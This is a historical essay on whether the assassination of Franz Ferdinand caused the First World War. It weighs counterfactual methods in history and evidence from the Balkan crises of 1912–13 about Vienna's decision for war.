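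By 1914, Europe's great powers had not fought one another for forty-three years. Someone who knew only this might have put the chance of such a war in the following year at around 2 percent. William Mulligan, whose history of the war's origins Weinrich considers perhaps the best recent survey, calls the peace a "striking achievement" that needs explaining as much as the war does. He agrees with Afflerbach that a general war was not a probable outcome of the powers' rivalries.

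But Mulligan also thinks the danger grew after 1911, especially in 1913. Austria-Hungary stopped trusting joint action by the great powers and sent Serbia an ultimatum on its own in October 1913. Russia took a harder line after the dispute over Liman von Sanders. In May 1914 the Germans found out that Britain was discussing a naval agreement with Russia, and Bethmann Hollweg became less confident that the British would restrain their partners. By June, Mulligan concludes, leaders in Vienna, St Petersburg and Berlin had all decided to defend their interests more assertively. An observer who called a great war improbable may well have been right in 1910 but could have been wrong on 27 June 1914, for reasons that almost nobody outside those three governments could have seen.

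## What a counterfactual can prove

Nobody can rerun the summer of 1914 with the archduke alive. To say that his survival would have kept the peace is to make a claim about events that never happened, and so is saying that war would have come anyway. Many historians distrust such claims, but it is hard to argue about the causes of a single war without them.

### Why a single case needs one

Historians can't test what caused the war the way doctors test a drug, by giving it to some patients and not to others, because they have only one outbreak of war in 1914 to study. Comparing it with earlier crises helps a little. The philosopher Daniel Nolan, in *The Possibilities of History*, suggests asking why a global war broke out in 1914 but not in 1911, the year of the Agadir crisis. But between those years Serbia grew, Russia rearmed, Ottoman power in Europe collapsed and the archduke died, and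 a single comparison can't show which of these changes mattered.

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that analysts with few cases and many possible causes must argue counterfactually, by imagining one cause away and asking whether the rest would have been enough to produce the outcome. Statistical studies also rely on counterfactual assumptions, unless they use data from a real experiment. Someone who compares crises with and without arms races, for example, has to assume that the two groups would otherwise have turned out alike.

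Beebee (2022), in *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation*, counts the close connection between causes and counterfactuals among the few things that nearly all philosophers accept. But the connection isn't perfect, because some events are overdetermined. In Nolan's example, a clumsy houseguest breaks the last of the wine glasses. The visit explains why no glasses are left, even if the owner, who is also clumsy, would have broken them all by now anyway.

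*Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History* (2022) argues that historians who ask "what if", a method that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, are looking for "difference makers" rather than causes in the philosopher's sense. Hardly anyone denies that the murder of Franz Ferdinand helped to cause the war. The dispute is over whether it made the difference between war and peace, or only between war in 1914 and war a little later.

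### Robinson's cigarettes

Maar (2014) writes in *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History* that most academic historians see little value in counterfactuals as a source of knowledge. In the classic attack, *What Is History?* (1961), E. H. Carr, the British historian of Soviet Russia, calls them a "parlour game" and suspects an emotional motive. Carr argues that nobody complains when a historian treats the Norman Conquest as bound to happen, because nobody wants to reverse it. But people object to the same treatment of the Russian Revolution because they suffered from it or still fear its results, and would like to imagine something more agreeable.

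Carr has a better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In his example, Jones is driving home from a party after drinking too much, in a car with bad brakes, when he kills Robinson, who is crossing the road at a blind corner to buy cigarettes. Robinson would be alive if he hadn't run out of cigarettes, but Carr thinks an inquiry into the accident should ignore this, because fixing brakes may save lives on the road and stopping people from smoking will not. Carr accepts that accidents change history, and he rejects Marx's idea that one accident makes up for another. But he argues that nobody can generalize from accidents, so they teach no lessons. On this view the wrong turn at Sarajevo is like Robinson's cigarettes, since wars don't generally begin because a driver missed a message.

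This is a good reason to study brakes, but it doesn't show that counterfactuals are false or unknowable. Carr's own test relies on one, because calling the brakes a real cause implies that Robinson would probably have lived if they had been better. Carr also writes that nothing in history is inevitable, except in the formal sense that a different outcome would have needed different causes. He says that where he once wrote "inevitable" he should have written "extremely probable". A historian who calls an outcome extremely probable has to consider how it might not have happened.

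Researchers can sometimes generalize from accidents. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, cites research by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken on attempts to assassinate national leaders. Whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck, so comparing successes with failures comes close to an experiment. Jones and Olken found that successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, while failed ones did not. This finding can't establish what Franz Ferdinand's death caused, but it suggests that researchers can study the effects of chance events across many cases.

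### Evans on chance and context

Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, renewed the attack in his book *Altered Pasts* (2013). Rosenfeld (2014), in *Whither 'What If' History?*, finds the book perceptive but flawed, and sums up its complaints as plausibility, politicization and popularity. Evans accepts that causal claims imply counterfactuals. But as Nolan reports, he considers the counterfactuals "downstream", meaning that historians first work out from the evidence what caused an event, and the counterfactual follows from that conclusion without helping them reach it. If Evans is right, Lebow can't discover why war came by imagining that the archduke survived, because he would already need to know why it came to say what survival would have changed.

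Nolan replies that historians go back and forth between the two kinds of claim, though he admits he doesn't know how to settle the matter. One point in his favor is that counterfactuals can lead people to new evidence. Levy cites a study in which the political scientist Frank Harvey asked whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 American election. Scholars had argued at length about George W. Bush's beliefs, but few had thought to examine Gore's. Harvey concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too, so counterfactuals don't always favor chance over larger forces.

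In his review of Lebow's 2014 book, Evans objects that writers of counterfactual history start from chance and then turn "rigidly determinist", as if one change had to lead to a whole series of others. He finds plenty of wishful thinking in the book, and he thinks the many contradictory worlds Lebow derives from one event show that the method is arbitrary.

Evans also separates the fates of individuals from their wider context. In 1942, as guards forced Lebow's mother onto a freight car bound for Auschwitz, she handed him, then a baby, to a French policeman, and a series of further chance events kept him alive. Evans accepts that chance governs fates like Lebow's and the archduke's, but he thinks it had far less to do with the Nazi extermination of Europe's Jews or with Europe's rush into war in 1913–14.

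He is surely right that the extermination would have gone on whatever happened to one child. But the child had no influence over German policy, while the archduke was heir to the throne of a state that had to decide between peace and war. How much one person's fate can change the context depends on who the person is. A general view about chance can't settle how much the archduke's fate mattered in 1914, though evidence about his influence in Vienna might.

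Lebow's two contradictory worlds are less of a problem than Evans suggests. Nolan points out that if John Wilkes Booth had failed to kill Abraham Lincoln, Lincoln would have been president in June 1865. But the question of who would have been president in 1990 has no single right answer, because the story could continue in many equally plausible ways. A counterfactual can be true if it holds in every realistic version of the story, however much those versions differ elsewhere. Lebow's worlds differ on whether Germany becomes a democracy, but there is no war in 1914 in either.

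Evans's charge of determinism is fair against some of these writers. Levy makes the same charge and finds it ironic that scholars use counterfactuals to show how contingent the world is and then speak with near certainty about what would have followed.

Lebow defends counterfactuals in general by arguing that they differ from factual history only in degree. Historians seldom have direct proof of motives and have to infer them. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) describes how he and Janice Gross Stein worked through archives in four countries and interviewed former officials, but still had no hard evidence of why Kennedy and Khrushchev made some of their key decisions. He also points out that Carr used a counterfactual when he maintained that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, since this implies that socialism would have developed differently without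 Stalin.

Evidence can count against a counterfactual, too. After the Cuban missile crisis, many Americans believed that Khrushchev would never have sent the missiles if Kennedy had looked more resolute. Soviet evidence later suggested that Khrushchev had sent them secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve. Lebow says in his 2009 article that counterfactuals can be falsified but never validated. His comparison with factual history is sound, but the difference of degree between the two can still be large. A document explaining Bethmann Hollweg's motives in July might yet turn up, but no document can record what the archduke would have said to Berchtold that month if he had survived.

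### Rules for judging a counterfactual

In 1996 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin published the first systematic rules for judging counterfactuals. Lebow and Levy have each revised them. The rules can't prove a counterfactual true, but they expose many bad ones.

A good counterfactual specifies both the change and the result clearly. "No war" is a vague result, because it might mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, and it might cover the summer of 1914 or several years. The change should also be a minimal rewrite of history, one that alters little else. Levy calls the failure of the Sarajevo plot an excellent example, because the plot was more likely to fail than to succeed. Imagining a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a poor way to explain the Cold War, since whatever made the country democratic would have changed many other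 things.

A different choice by a leader can also be a minimal rewrite, but Levy says this depends on why leaders didn't make that choice. We can reasonably imagine them taking an option they overlooked because a message went astray. To imagine them taking one they rejected because they thought its drawbacks too great or feared the reaction at home, we would have to change their reasons too.

The imagined world must also be consistent with itself and with the facts it leaves unchanged. Suppose someone argues that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Lebow points out that a president that hawkish might well have sent American troops to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Castro would then have fallen, and the Soviets would not have placed missiles in Cuba.

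The steps from the change to the result should follow well-supported theory. This is difficult in international politics, where Levy finds few established laws and Lebow finds none that everyone accepts. Levy therefore allows limited generalizations and other evidence, such as records of what leaders meant to do, but he insists that a theory have implications we can test somewhere in the real world. Lebow asks only that writers state the theories and assumptions they rely on. Levy's rule seems better, because a writer could satisfy Lebow's by openly stating a theory invented to support a single counterfactual.

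Finally, one has to ask what might have put history back on course. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that the Spanish Armada could easily have landed an army in 1588, and that Spain would almost certainly have conquered England. But they also expect that England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon, because Philip II's successor was much less capable. Levy calls an event that restores the original course a "redirecting counterfactual". He also wants scholars to test rival counterfactuals against each other, so the claim that war would have come anyway has to meet the same standards as Lebow's.

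### Why long chains are weak

Even a careful counterfactual gets weaker with each added step. If a result depends on five steps, and each is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole chain is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. For a five-step chain to have an even chance, each step must be about 87 percent likely.

Lebow illustrates the problem by imagining a world in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and so prevents both world wars and the Holocaust. Mozart invents a new style, other artists take it up, romanticism loses ground, and nationalism stays mild enough for Europe to remain at peace. If each step in such a story has a 50 percent chance, the whole story has about a 3 percent chance with five steps and about 0.4 percent with eight.

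These figures give the chance of one route, and other routes may lead to the same result. If two independent routes each have a 33 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 55 percent.

Lebow claims that if the archduke had survived, there would have been no great war in 1914. This requires only that Austria-Hungary not attack Serbia that summer and that no other quarrel start a great-power war before the end of the year. If each condition is 90 percent likely, the claim has an 81 percent chance of being right.

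His better world needs far more. Franz Ferdinand's reforms must work, the German parliament must win its fight over military spending, Germany must become a democracy, the Russian Empire must break up, the Bolsheviks must fail, and the physicists must keep their pledge not to build a bomb. If each step had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all six would be about 26 percent, and 80 percent seems too high for the physicists' pledge.

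The same arithmetic applies to the war that happened. After the murder, Austria-Hungary had to choose war, Germany had to support it, Tisza had to give way, Russia had to stand by Serbia, Germany had to attack in the west, and Britain had to join in. If each of these six steps was 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of this war on 29 June was also about 26 percent. Goertz and Levy describe a similar chain in Levy's account of the crisis, in which Germany would not have backed Austria-Hungary unless it believed that Britain would stay out.

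A great war may still have been probable, even though it took many steps to reach. Some steps were probably close to certain once the earlier ones had happened. For example, Germany's war plan called for an attack in the west once war with Russia had begun. The powers might also have reached a great war by another route. Almost any real history looks improbable if it is divided into enough steps.

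The chain does show why it is easier to argue that the war would not have happened than to say what would have happened instead. If each step to war was necessary, a single failure would have prevented this war, whereas Lebow's better world requires every step towards it to succeed. People who think a great war would have come anyway also need a chain: another crisis, another decision to fight and another failure to stop the fighting from spreading. However, several crises would give that chain several chances to occur.

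### Which claims about 1914 pass

The claim that there would have been no general war in the summer of 1914 without the murder fits these rules well. The change is small, the result is clear, and a few weeks leave little time for another crisis to cause the war anyway. The claim is weakest on theory, because we can't use a general law to work out what Vienna would have done, so it depends on evidence about particular people. It is also less secure if the archduke survives an attack than if nobody attacks him.

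The claim that Austria-Hungary would not have attacked Serbia without the blank check is also fairly strong. Levy recommends comparing a counterfactual with a similar real case when there is one, and December 1912 is close, since Austria-Hungary gave up its plan to attack after Germany withdrew support. However, the 1912 crisis did not involve the murder of the heir to the throne. Removing the German promise also requires a larger change to history than redirecting the archduke's car, because Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg had reasons for giving it.

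Niall Ferguson has proposed two much weaker counterfactuals. He suggests that a larger German army might have averted the war by making Germany feel safer. Lebow objects that Ferguson himself calls the necessary spending politically impossible in 1913, and that France and Russia could have enlarged their own armies in response. Ferguson also suggests that if Britain had stood aside in 1914, even for a few weeks, Europe might have become something like today's European Union. That would have required Germany to defeat both France and Russia, treat them generously, reconcile them to its leadership and start no more wars.

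Lebow claims that peace would probably have lasted beyond 1917. His argument starts from a good minimal rewrite of history, but it has trouble with later events that could have led back to war. Levy, for example, expects that German leaders would eventually have found a new pretext for war.

The claim that war would have come "sooner or later" is too vague to meet the rule of clarity unless it specifies who would have fought and by when, for example "Germany and Russia would have been at war by the end of 1917".

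## Would Franz Ferdinand have kept Austria-Hungary out of war?

Earlier crises offer some evidence of what Vienna would have done if Franz Ferdinand had lived. In the twenty months before Sarajevo, when he was still alive, Austria-Hungary came close to war over the Balkans three times but stayed at peace. Jack Levy and William Mulligan compare these crises with the July Crisis in *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021). They conclude that the assassination not only gave Vienna's hawks a pretext but also removed the most powerful advocate of peace in Austria-Hungary and changed how its government reached decisions. They argue that a similar crisis would probably have ended differently with the archduke still present.

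Levy's support for Lebow on this point is unexpected, because Levy also thinks that German leaders would have found another pretext for war before 1917. But the two positions are compatible, since the archduke might have kept Austria-Hungary out of war in the summer of 1914 without removing Germany's reasons to fight in 1915 or 1916.

### Why the earlier crises are a useful comparison

In *First World War*, an article for History Today, Mulligan asks why a general war did not break out much earlier if the international system was so militarized. The 2021 study takes the test that Levy and Vasquez set for the crises since 1905 and applies it to the Balkans. A cause that was about as strong in October 1913 as in July 1914 may have been necessary for war, but it cannot by itself explain why only the later crisis ended in one.

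This counts against any explanation that relies only on nationalism, the generals' faith in the offensive or the existence of two alliance groups. The Balkan crises are better evidence than the Moroccan ones because they more closely resembled July 1914. They arose in the same region, and Austria-Hungary was trying to stop Serbia or its neighbor Montenegro from gaining at its expense. Franz Joseph, Berchtold, Bethmann Hollweg, Sazonov and Grey held the same offices throughout.

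Some causes that historians call long-term were not constant, though. In *The Origins of WWI* (2015, first published in 1988), Samuel Williamson finds that the alliances, the military plans and the national movements in the Balkans all changed dramatically after 1911. A comparison over only twenty months can still rule out the slowest causes, but not several that changed faster.

The method also assumes that different outcomes need different causes, which isn't true if chance plays a part. If each of the four crises had the same one in four chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war would be about 68 percent. So the fact that the fourth crisis ended in war does not prove that anything important had changed. To show that something had, we need to know how the other crises ended and whether people in Vienna were deciding differently in 1914.

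### Three crises that ended in peace

The first of the three began in November 1912, when Serbian troops fighting the Ottomans crossed northern Albania and reached the Adriatic. Serbia wanted to keep a port there. To prevent this, Austria-Hungary insisted that the coast belong to an independent Albania.

Russia kept conscripts in uniform after their service should have ended, which gave it 1.2 million extra troops, according to Williamson. Austria-Hungary called up 200,000 reservists and stationed many of them in Galicia, its province on the Russian border. People in the border provinces rushed to withdraw their money from the banks, and in December the Austrian and Hungarian authorities passed emergency laws in case of war. The war ministry in Vienna and General Potiorek in Sarajevo pressed for action.

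On 11 December Franz Joseph heard the arguments at Schönbrunn Palace. Berchtold wanted to keep negotiating, and the emperor agreed. Germany was already less keen to fight, and Russia had told Serbia it would not go to war over a harbor. Six days later the great powers' ambassadors began meeting in London under Grey's chairmanship. They quickly agreed that Albania would have the coast and that Serbia would get only a trade route to the sea. The Austrian and Russian armies kept facing each other until March 1913, when the two governments agreed to start sending men home.

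By then a second crisis had begun over Scutari, a town in northern Albania that Montenegro was besieging with Serbian help. The ambassadors in London assigned the town to Albania. Russia accepted this after Austria-Hungary agreed that Serbia could have Djakova, another disputed town. In April several of the powers blockaded the Montenegrin coast and the Serbian troops left, but Montenegro took Scutari on the 23rd. Austria-Hungary then prepared to attack without waiting for the other powers. King Nicholas of Montenegro gave up the town in early May, two days after ministers in Vienna met to approve military measures.

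The third crisis came in October 1913. Serbia had beaten Bulgaria that summer in the Second Balkan War, and its troops had moved back into Albania after an uprising near the border. On 18 October Vienna gave Serbia eight days to leave, this time without going to a conference. Russia advised the Serbs to comply, and they withdrew before the deadline.

1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions Austria Hungary* counts four occasions on which Vienna seemed on the verge of war, and attributes the peace each time either to restraint or to a Serbian or Montenegrin withdrawal. Restraint in Vienna kept the peace in December 1912, but in May and October 1913 Austria-Hungary threatened force and the other side gave way. The fourth occasion is presumably July 1913, when Berchtold considered stepping in to help Bulgaria. If Serbia had refused to leave Albania in October 1913, there might have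 been a war while Franz Ferdinand was still alive.

In all three crises, however, Vienna demanded something its opponent could concede. King Nicholas could leave Scutari, and the Serbs could leave Albania. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary's ministers wanted their demands refused. Any explanation of why 1914 was different has to account for this change.

### What had changed by the summer of 1914

Levy and Mulligan do not think the murder was the only difference. They accept that power, alliances and reputation also mattered, and add that one has to look at how these changed in the Balkans as well as among the great powers.

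Serbia had come out of the Balkan Wars with more territory and experienced commanders, and Romania's drift away from Vienna threatened to give the empire another border to defend. When the tsar visited the Romanian port of Constantsa in June 1914, Sazonov crossed into Transylvania, a Hungarian region with three million Romanians. Williamson writes that this thoroughly alarmed Vienna and convinced Berchtold that Romania was lost.

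Russia was stronger, and it had also told Serbia to give way three times since 1909. After another retreat, Serbia might have looked for a different protector, and Austria-Hungary's leaders might have concluded that Russia would always back down. They seem to have been reaching that conclusion already. They had got what they wanted from Montenegro and Serbia by threatening them, and Williamson finds that they grew increasingly fond of this method.

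Germany and Austria-Hungary also trusted each other less. German civilian leaders had advised caution in the Balkan crises, even though Wilhelm sometimes sounded more belligerent, so Vienna was unsure of German help in the next one. German leaders could not be certain that Austria-Hungary would still be a useful ally after another disappointment.

Grey made Britain's naval talks with Russia more damaging in Berlin by denying them when the Germans asked. German intelligence had found out about the talks almost at once, so Berlin could no longer accept his assurances without question and had to wonder what else Britain had arranged, perhaps with France.

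Finally, in July 1914 Germany gave Austria-Hungary the firm support it had withheld in December 1912. Kronenbitter (2017), in *Austria-Hungary's Decision for War in 1914*, argues that this dramatically improved the strategic odds as Vienna saw them. Compared with the winter of 1912–13, July 1914 looked to Vienna like an opportunity.

These changes help explain why a crisis in 1914 was more dangerous than one in 1912, but Levy and Mulligan find the explanation incomplete without the murder. The timing supports them, since Serbia had already grown and Bulgaria had already lost when the crisis of October 1913 ended peacefully. The later changes, such as the naval talks and Romania's drift toward Russia, had taken place by mid-June 1914. Yet senior officials in Vienna spent March to mid-June looking for new policies, and the memorandum they had drafted by 24 June proposed a diplomatic campaign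 in the Balkans.

Ten days later the mood was entirely different. Williamson writes in *Confrontation with Serbia* (1993) that by 4 July every senior Habsburg policymaker but one was prepared to consider war against Serbia. Germany did not promise its support until the next day, so the promise can't explain why Vienna had become willing to fight, though it may explain why Vienna went through with it. Williamson thinks Austria-Hungary probably would not have gone to war without German assurances, but adds that Berchtold and Conrad might have staged some military action anyway, perhaps by inventing a border incident.

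Germany then pushed in the same direction. On 8 July Baron Franz von Haymerle, a diplomat at the Austro-Hungarian embassy in Berlin, wrote to Vienna that people in the German Foreign Office were pressing the Austrians from all sides to act. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, quotes this letter as evidence of how closely the two countries' elites agreed.

The contrast between 24 June and 4 July is the best evidence that the murder mattered, because hardly anything else could have changed Vienna's position so much in ten days. But the murder was a provocation that seemed to demand a response, and it also removed someone who would have had a say in that response. The contrast doesn't show how much each contributed to Vienna's change of mind. If nearly all of the change came from the provocation, an attack that only wounded the archduke might also have led to war.

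### The archduke's influence in Vienna

Franz Ferdinand could not decide foreign policy. The emperor decided it, advised by the foreign minister and, on important matters, by the other joint ministers and the prime ministers of Austria and Hungary. The archduke's influence came from being heir, his role in the army and an office he had turned into something like a second government.

This office was his military chancellery, headed first by Alexander von Brosch and then by another officer, Carl von Bardolff. Williamson (1974), in *Influence, Power, and the Policy Process*, uses its files to show how far its influence reached. Potiorek regularly sent it copies of his reports on Bosnia. Bardolff wrote a series of papers on the Balkans for the archduke, and the files include his summary of a meeting between ministries in December 1913. Count Karl Stürgkh, the Austrian prime minister, wrote to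 Franz Ferdinand in January and February 1914. The archduke also exchanged letters directly with Berchtold, including several in July 1913, during the Second Balkan War.

He could also influence appointments. After a bitter campaign, he succeeded in removing the war minister, Franz von Schönaich. His support had helped make Conrad chief of the general staff, and by September 1913 Bardolff was discussing Conrad's replacement with the head of the emperor's military chancellery.

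Williamson argues that historians of the July Crisis had generally overlooked what happened to this system on 28 June. Until then, ministers, generals and court officials had to consider the archduke's strong and often peaceful views on foreign policy. After his murder they no longer did, and even Franz Joseph was spared the irritation of explaining his decisions to an insistent nephew. Williamson concludes that the murder helped speed up the decision for war as well as providing the occasion for it.

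The evidence for consultation is good, but ministers could have consulted Franz Ferdinand and then ignored him. Franz Joseph had never been fond of his nephew. A book review in the New Statesman (2014) describes the emperor as contemptuous and remote towards him when he became heir in 1889. The archduke's later marriage to Sophie, whose family ranked too low for a Habsburg match, made things worse. This coldness would not have stopped the emperor from hearing him out in July 1914, but it is hard to imagine Franz Joseph giving way out of affection or respect.

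Franz Ferdinand also had influence that didn't depend on his uncle's feelings. The emperor had been seriously ill that spring, and every minister and general in Vienna knew that the archduke might be their ruler within months. He also had a reputation for holding grudges. Berchtold, who was not especially forceful, had good reason to avoid starting a war that the next emperor opposed.

### What Franz Ferdinand wanted

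Rauchensteiner warns against judging the archduke's views on war from his overbearing manner. The archduke was not a pacifist, but Rauchensteiner says his reasons for avoiding war were practical. Franz Ferdinand saw that an attack on Serbia was bound to bring Russia in on Serbia's side. He wanted to revive the League of the Three Emperors, which had linked Austria-Hungary with Germany and Russia in the 1870s and 1880s. He would gladly have exchanged the alliance with Italy for one with Russia, and he did not want his country tied too closely to Germany.

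These were settled views about the empire's interests, so he is more likely to have held to them in 1914. Williamson adds that he desperately wanted the dynasty to survive and thought good relations with Russia would help. He also hoped to reduce Hungary's power when he came to the throne, so he could hardly have wanted a foreign war first.

One episode counts seriously against the view of Franz Ferdinand as the guardian of peace. In late November and December 1912 he supported military action, and at Schönbrunn on 11 December he argued for attacking Serbia, which Berchtold opposed. Kronenbitter writes that even Franz Ferdinand, usually the most outspoken opponent of confrontation with Russia, briefly supported a policy that risked one.

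Rauchensteiner calls this plea for war limited and treats it as an isolated departure from what the archduke believed before and after. That seems right, since by February 1913 Franz Ferdinand was again warning against war with Russia, and he did not return to the idea of attacking Serbia. But the exception came in the crisis that most resembled July 1914. Serbia was gaining ground, the army was demanding action, and Germany had apparently encouraged Austria-Hungary in November. If he could change his mind under those conditions, he might have done so again after surviving a bomb attack.

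The episode could also support the view that Franz Ferdinand would have kept Austria-Hungary out of war, since his enthusiasm for war passed within weeks, whereas Conrad's never did. But Germany's retreat in December 1912 may have helped the archduke reconsider, and in July 1914 Germany did not retreat until very late.

During 1913 Franz Ferdinand supported what Williamson calls "militant diplomacy, but not militant action". He was willing to threaten Serbia or Montenegro but did not want to fight them. Rauchensteiner reports that it took considerable effort to get him to agree even to the threats.

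Franz Ferdinand's opposition to war brought him into conflict with Conrad, whom he had long sponsored. The discovery in May 1913 that Colonel Alfred Redl, a former senior intelligence officer, had been spying for Russia badly damaged their relationship. That autumn the archduke's criticism during army maneuvers hurt Conrad, who offered to resign. Franz Ferdinand refused, on the grounds that the army should not have three chiefs of staff in two years. Most people assumed that Conrad would have another job by the end of 1914.

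If the archduke had lived, then, Conrad, the army's loudest advocate of war, might soon have been replaced. Rauchensteiner doubts that this would have made the army much more peaceful. Many of the empire's senior generals shared Conrad's belief in striking before the military balance got worse, and some of his possible successors thought even less about politics than he did. In any case, Conrad was still in office in July 1914, and a successor appointed in December would have come too late to affect a crisis that summer.

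### No attempt and a failed attempt

The case that Austria-Hungary would have stayed at peace is strongest if nobody attacked Franz Ferdinand at all. But that scenario is almost no help in judging his influence, because without the provocation of an attack he would have had no war to argue against.

A failed assassination attempt would still have provided most of the provocation. If the archduke had left Sarajevo after the bomb bounced off his car, the generals and the younger diplomats in the foreign ministry would have demanded action against Belgrade, and he would have been there to answer them. This scenario is a harder and better test of the claim that he would have kept the peace, because the government would have had a reason to fight. It is also close to the case Levy and Mulligan have in mind, a crisis under similar conditions with Franz Ferdinand still present.

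Even this version is an imperfect test, because a failed attack would have been a weaker provocation. Nobody would have had to justify leaving the murder of the next emperor unpunished, and Wilhelm would have been angry but not grieving. Williamson argues that the archduke's death helped secure German support and persuaded leaders in Vienna, wrongly, that the tsar would not defend people who murdered royalty. Both effects would have been smaller if the victims had been a few officers and bystanders. So if peace had followed a failed attempt, the archduke would deserve only part of the credit.

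Princip fired twice, and one shot killed Sophie. Suppose the other had missed. Franz Ferdinand was devoted to his wife, and in the first weeks after her death his practical reasons for avoiding war with Russia might have counted for little. The rest of the court had never fully accepted her and might have cared less than he did about avenging her. The man whom Levy and Mulligan see as the main obstacle to war could then have become its strongest supporter. This does not refute them, since the plot could have failed in many other ways, but it shows that whether the archduke would have argued for peace depends partly on how he survived.

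### Would his view have prevailed?

If the archduke had survived the bomb and come back to Vienna opposed to war, very few people there would have agreed with him. According to Kronenbitter, the elites in Vienna and Budapest had learned from the crises since 1912 that they had to act forcefully, and hardly anyone besides Franz Ferdinand wanted to play for time. Many younger diplomats admired Berchtold's predecessor, Count Alois Lexa von Aehrenthal, who had annexed Bosnia, and hoped that a bolder foreign policy would revive the empire. One of them, Leopold von Andrian-Werburg, later wrote, "We have started the war, not the Germans and even less the Entente".

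The emperor and Tisza are a bigger problem for the view that Franz Ferdinand would have kept the peace. Kronenbitter finds that both first showed they were ready for war in the autumn of 1913, while Franz Ferdinand was still alive. If he is right, Franz Ferdinand had not stopped the leadership's views from hardening. He had not stopped the October ultimatum either, and Vienna might have had to carry out its threat if the Serbs had stayed in Albania.

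Tisza, though, was the one senior figure who held out against war in July 1914. He feared, among other things, that Romania would attack Transylvania while the army was fighting Serbia. Franz Ferdinand also cared a great deal about keeping Romania friendly, so the two men had some common ground. They would still have been awkward allies, because Hungarians regarded Franz Ferdinand with what 1914-1918-online calls "fear and loathing", and Tisza might have distrusted any policy he recommended.

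The meeting at Schönbrunn in December 1912 raises a further doubt. It is the clearest case of the archduke and Berchtold disagreeing about war in front of the emperor, and the emperor sided with Berchtold, who opposed war. In July 1914 Berchtold wanted war, so if Franz Joseph had again preferred his foreign minister's advice to his nephew's, Austria-Hungary would still have gone to war. For most of 1913, Franz Ferdinand and Berchtold had wanted roughly the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much of Austria-Hungary's restraint was the archduke's doing.

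One meeting is weak evidence. It is also usually easier to talk a cautious old emperor out of a war than into one. Franz Ferdinand was asking him to take a large risk in December 1912, but would have been asking him to avoid one in July 1914.

The way Vienna reached its decision gives better grounds for thinking that Franz Ferdinand could have succeeded. Franz Joseph wanted Tisza's agreement as well as Germany's before going to war, and Tisza's objections alone delayed the decision for a week after the ministers met on 7 July. Tisza gave way when he had nobody important on his side. If the heir to the throne had also opposed war, Tisza could have held out longer, and Berchtold would have had to choose between the generals and his future emperor. Kronenbitter himself links the lack of thorough questioning of Berchtold's policy to the absence of the archduke, who used to dissent.

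If there was an 80 percent chance that Franz Ferdinand would have opposed war after a failed attack, and a 65 percent chance that he would then have prevailed, the chance of both is 52 percent. If there was also a 25 percent chance that Austria-Hungary would otherwise have held back for some other reason, the total chance that it would have held back rises to 64 percent. These inputs are guesses, but I would find it hard to defend much higher ones. The result supports Levy and Mulligan's "probably", but not the near certainty with which people sometimes say that a different turn in Sarajevo would have prevented the war.

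The archduke could also have won the argument in Vienna and still failed to keep the country out of war. After an attack on his own life, he would very likely have supported strong demands on Serbia, as he had supported threats in 1913, though presumably he would have wanted demands that Serbia could accept. But Russia, which had advised Serbia to give way in October 1913, was less willing to do so by the following summer. If the Serbs had refused with Russian backing, Franz Ferdinand would have had to back down in public or carry out a threat he had never wanted to use.

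## Would a later crisis have brought the same war?

If Austria-Hungary had held back in the summer of 1914, either because nobody attacked Franz Ferdinand or because he won the argument in Vienna, Europe would have entered 1915 with the same alliances, the same arms race and mostly the same leaders. In his chapter for Goertz and Levy's volume, Levy doubts that even a negotiated settlement of the July Crisis would have survived the next crisis, which he thinks would have come within months or a few years. Lebow complains that people who think war was inevitable assume the dangerous trends would have grown stronger without explaining why, but Levy does give a reason, Germany's fear of Russia.

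### Russia's army and Germany's options

In December 1913 Russia and France concluded a railway agreement that by 1917 or 1918 would have let Russia move its mobilized divisions to the front up to 30 percent faster, according to Stevenson (2016) in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*. On 7 July 1914 the Russian legislature gave final approval to the Great Programme, which was to enlarge the army over four years. Lambi reports in *Epilogue* that German officers in 1914 thought the French army was suffering from poor morale and from the change from two years' military service to three. That disruption would have been over in a couple of years, and France would have had a larger trained army.

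Lebow and Levy agree on most of this, but they disagree about whether the German generals would have gone to war before 1917 or reached that year without a war and become cautious.

Germany could also have tried to keep up. In 1912 it had decided to modernize its fortifications on the Russian border, and by 1914 it was planning new trunk railways. Stevenson explains that these projects were meant to keep its plan to attack France first workable. They would have taken years to finish, so the people planning them can't all have assumed that war had to come before 1917. Lebow rules out a larger German army because there was no money for one, but fortresses and railways might have given Germany some time without a larger army.

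Stevenson compares the arms race before 1914 with two earlier ones on land. The race of the late 1860s ended in the Franco-Prussian War. Another began in 1887 in much the same way, but by 1893 it had settled into a fairly stable balance, with both sides better prepared than before. Two cases are too few to estimate the odds of war, but the second shows that such a race could level off.

Russia's growth was not guaranteed either. Stevenson attributes its revival after 1909 partly to good harvests, which calmed unrest and filled the treasury after four years of poor harvests and tight budgets. A few bad years, or a revolution, could have delayed the Great Programme and made German fears less urgent. Russia's weakness after its defeat by Japan had undercut the case for larger armies in Berlin and Vienna, and neither government attacked, though a weak Russia might have tempted some German generals.

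### How Germany could have started a war

1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* traces German generals' requests for a preventive war back to the 1870s, when the elder Moltke put them to Bismarck. It also finds that the chancellor, not the generals, controlled armament policy. Bismarck and his successors had refused to start a preventive war. Levy thinks the pressure on chancellors grew as the deadline approached, which is plausible, but their record of refusing makes it hard to treat a German attack before 1917 as nearly certain.

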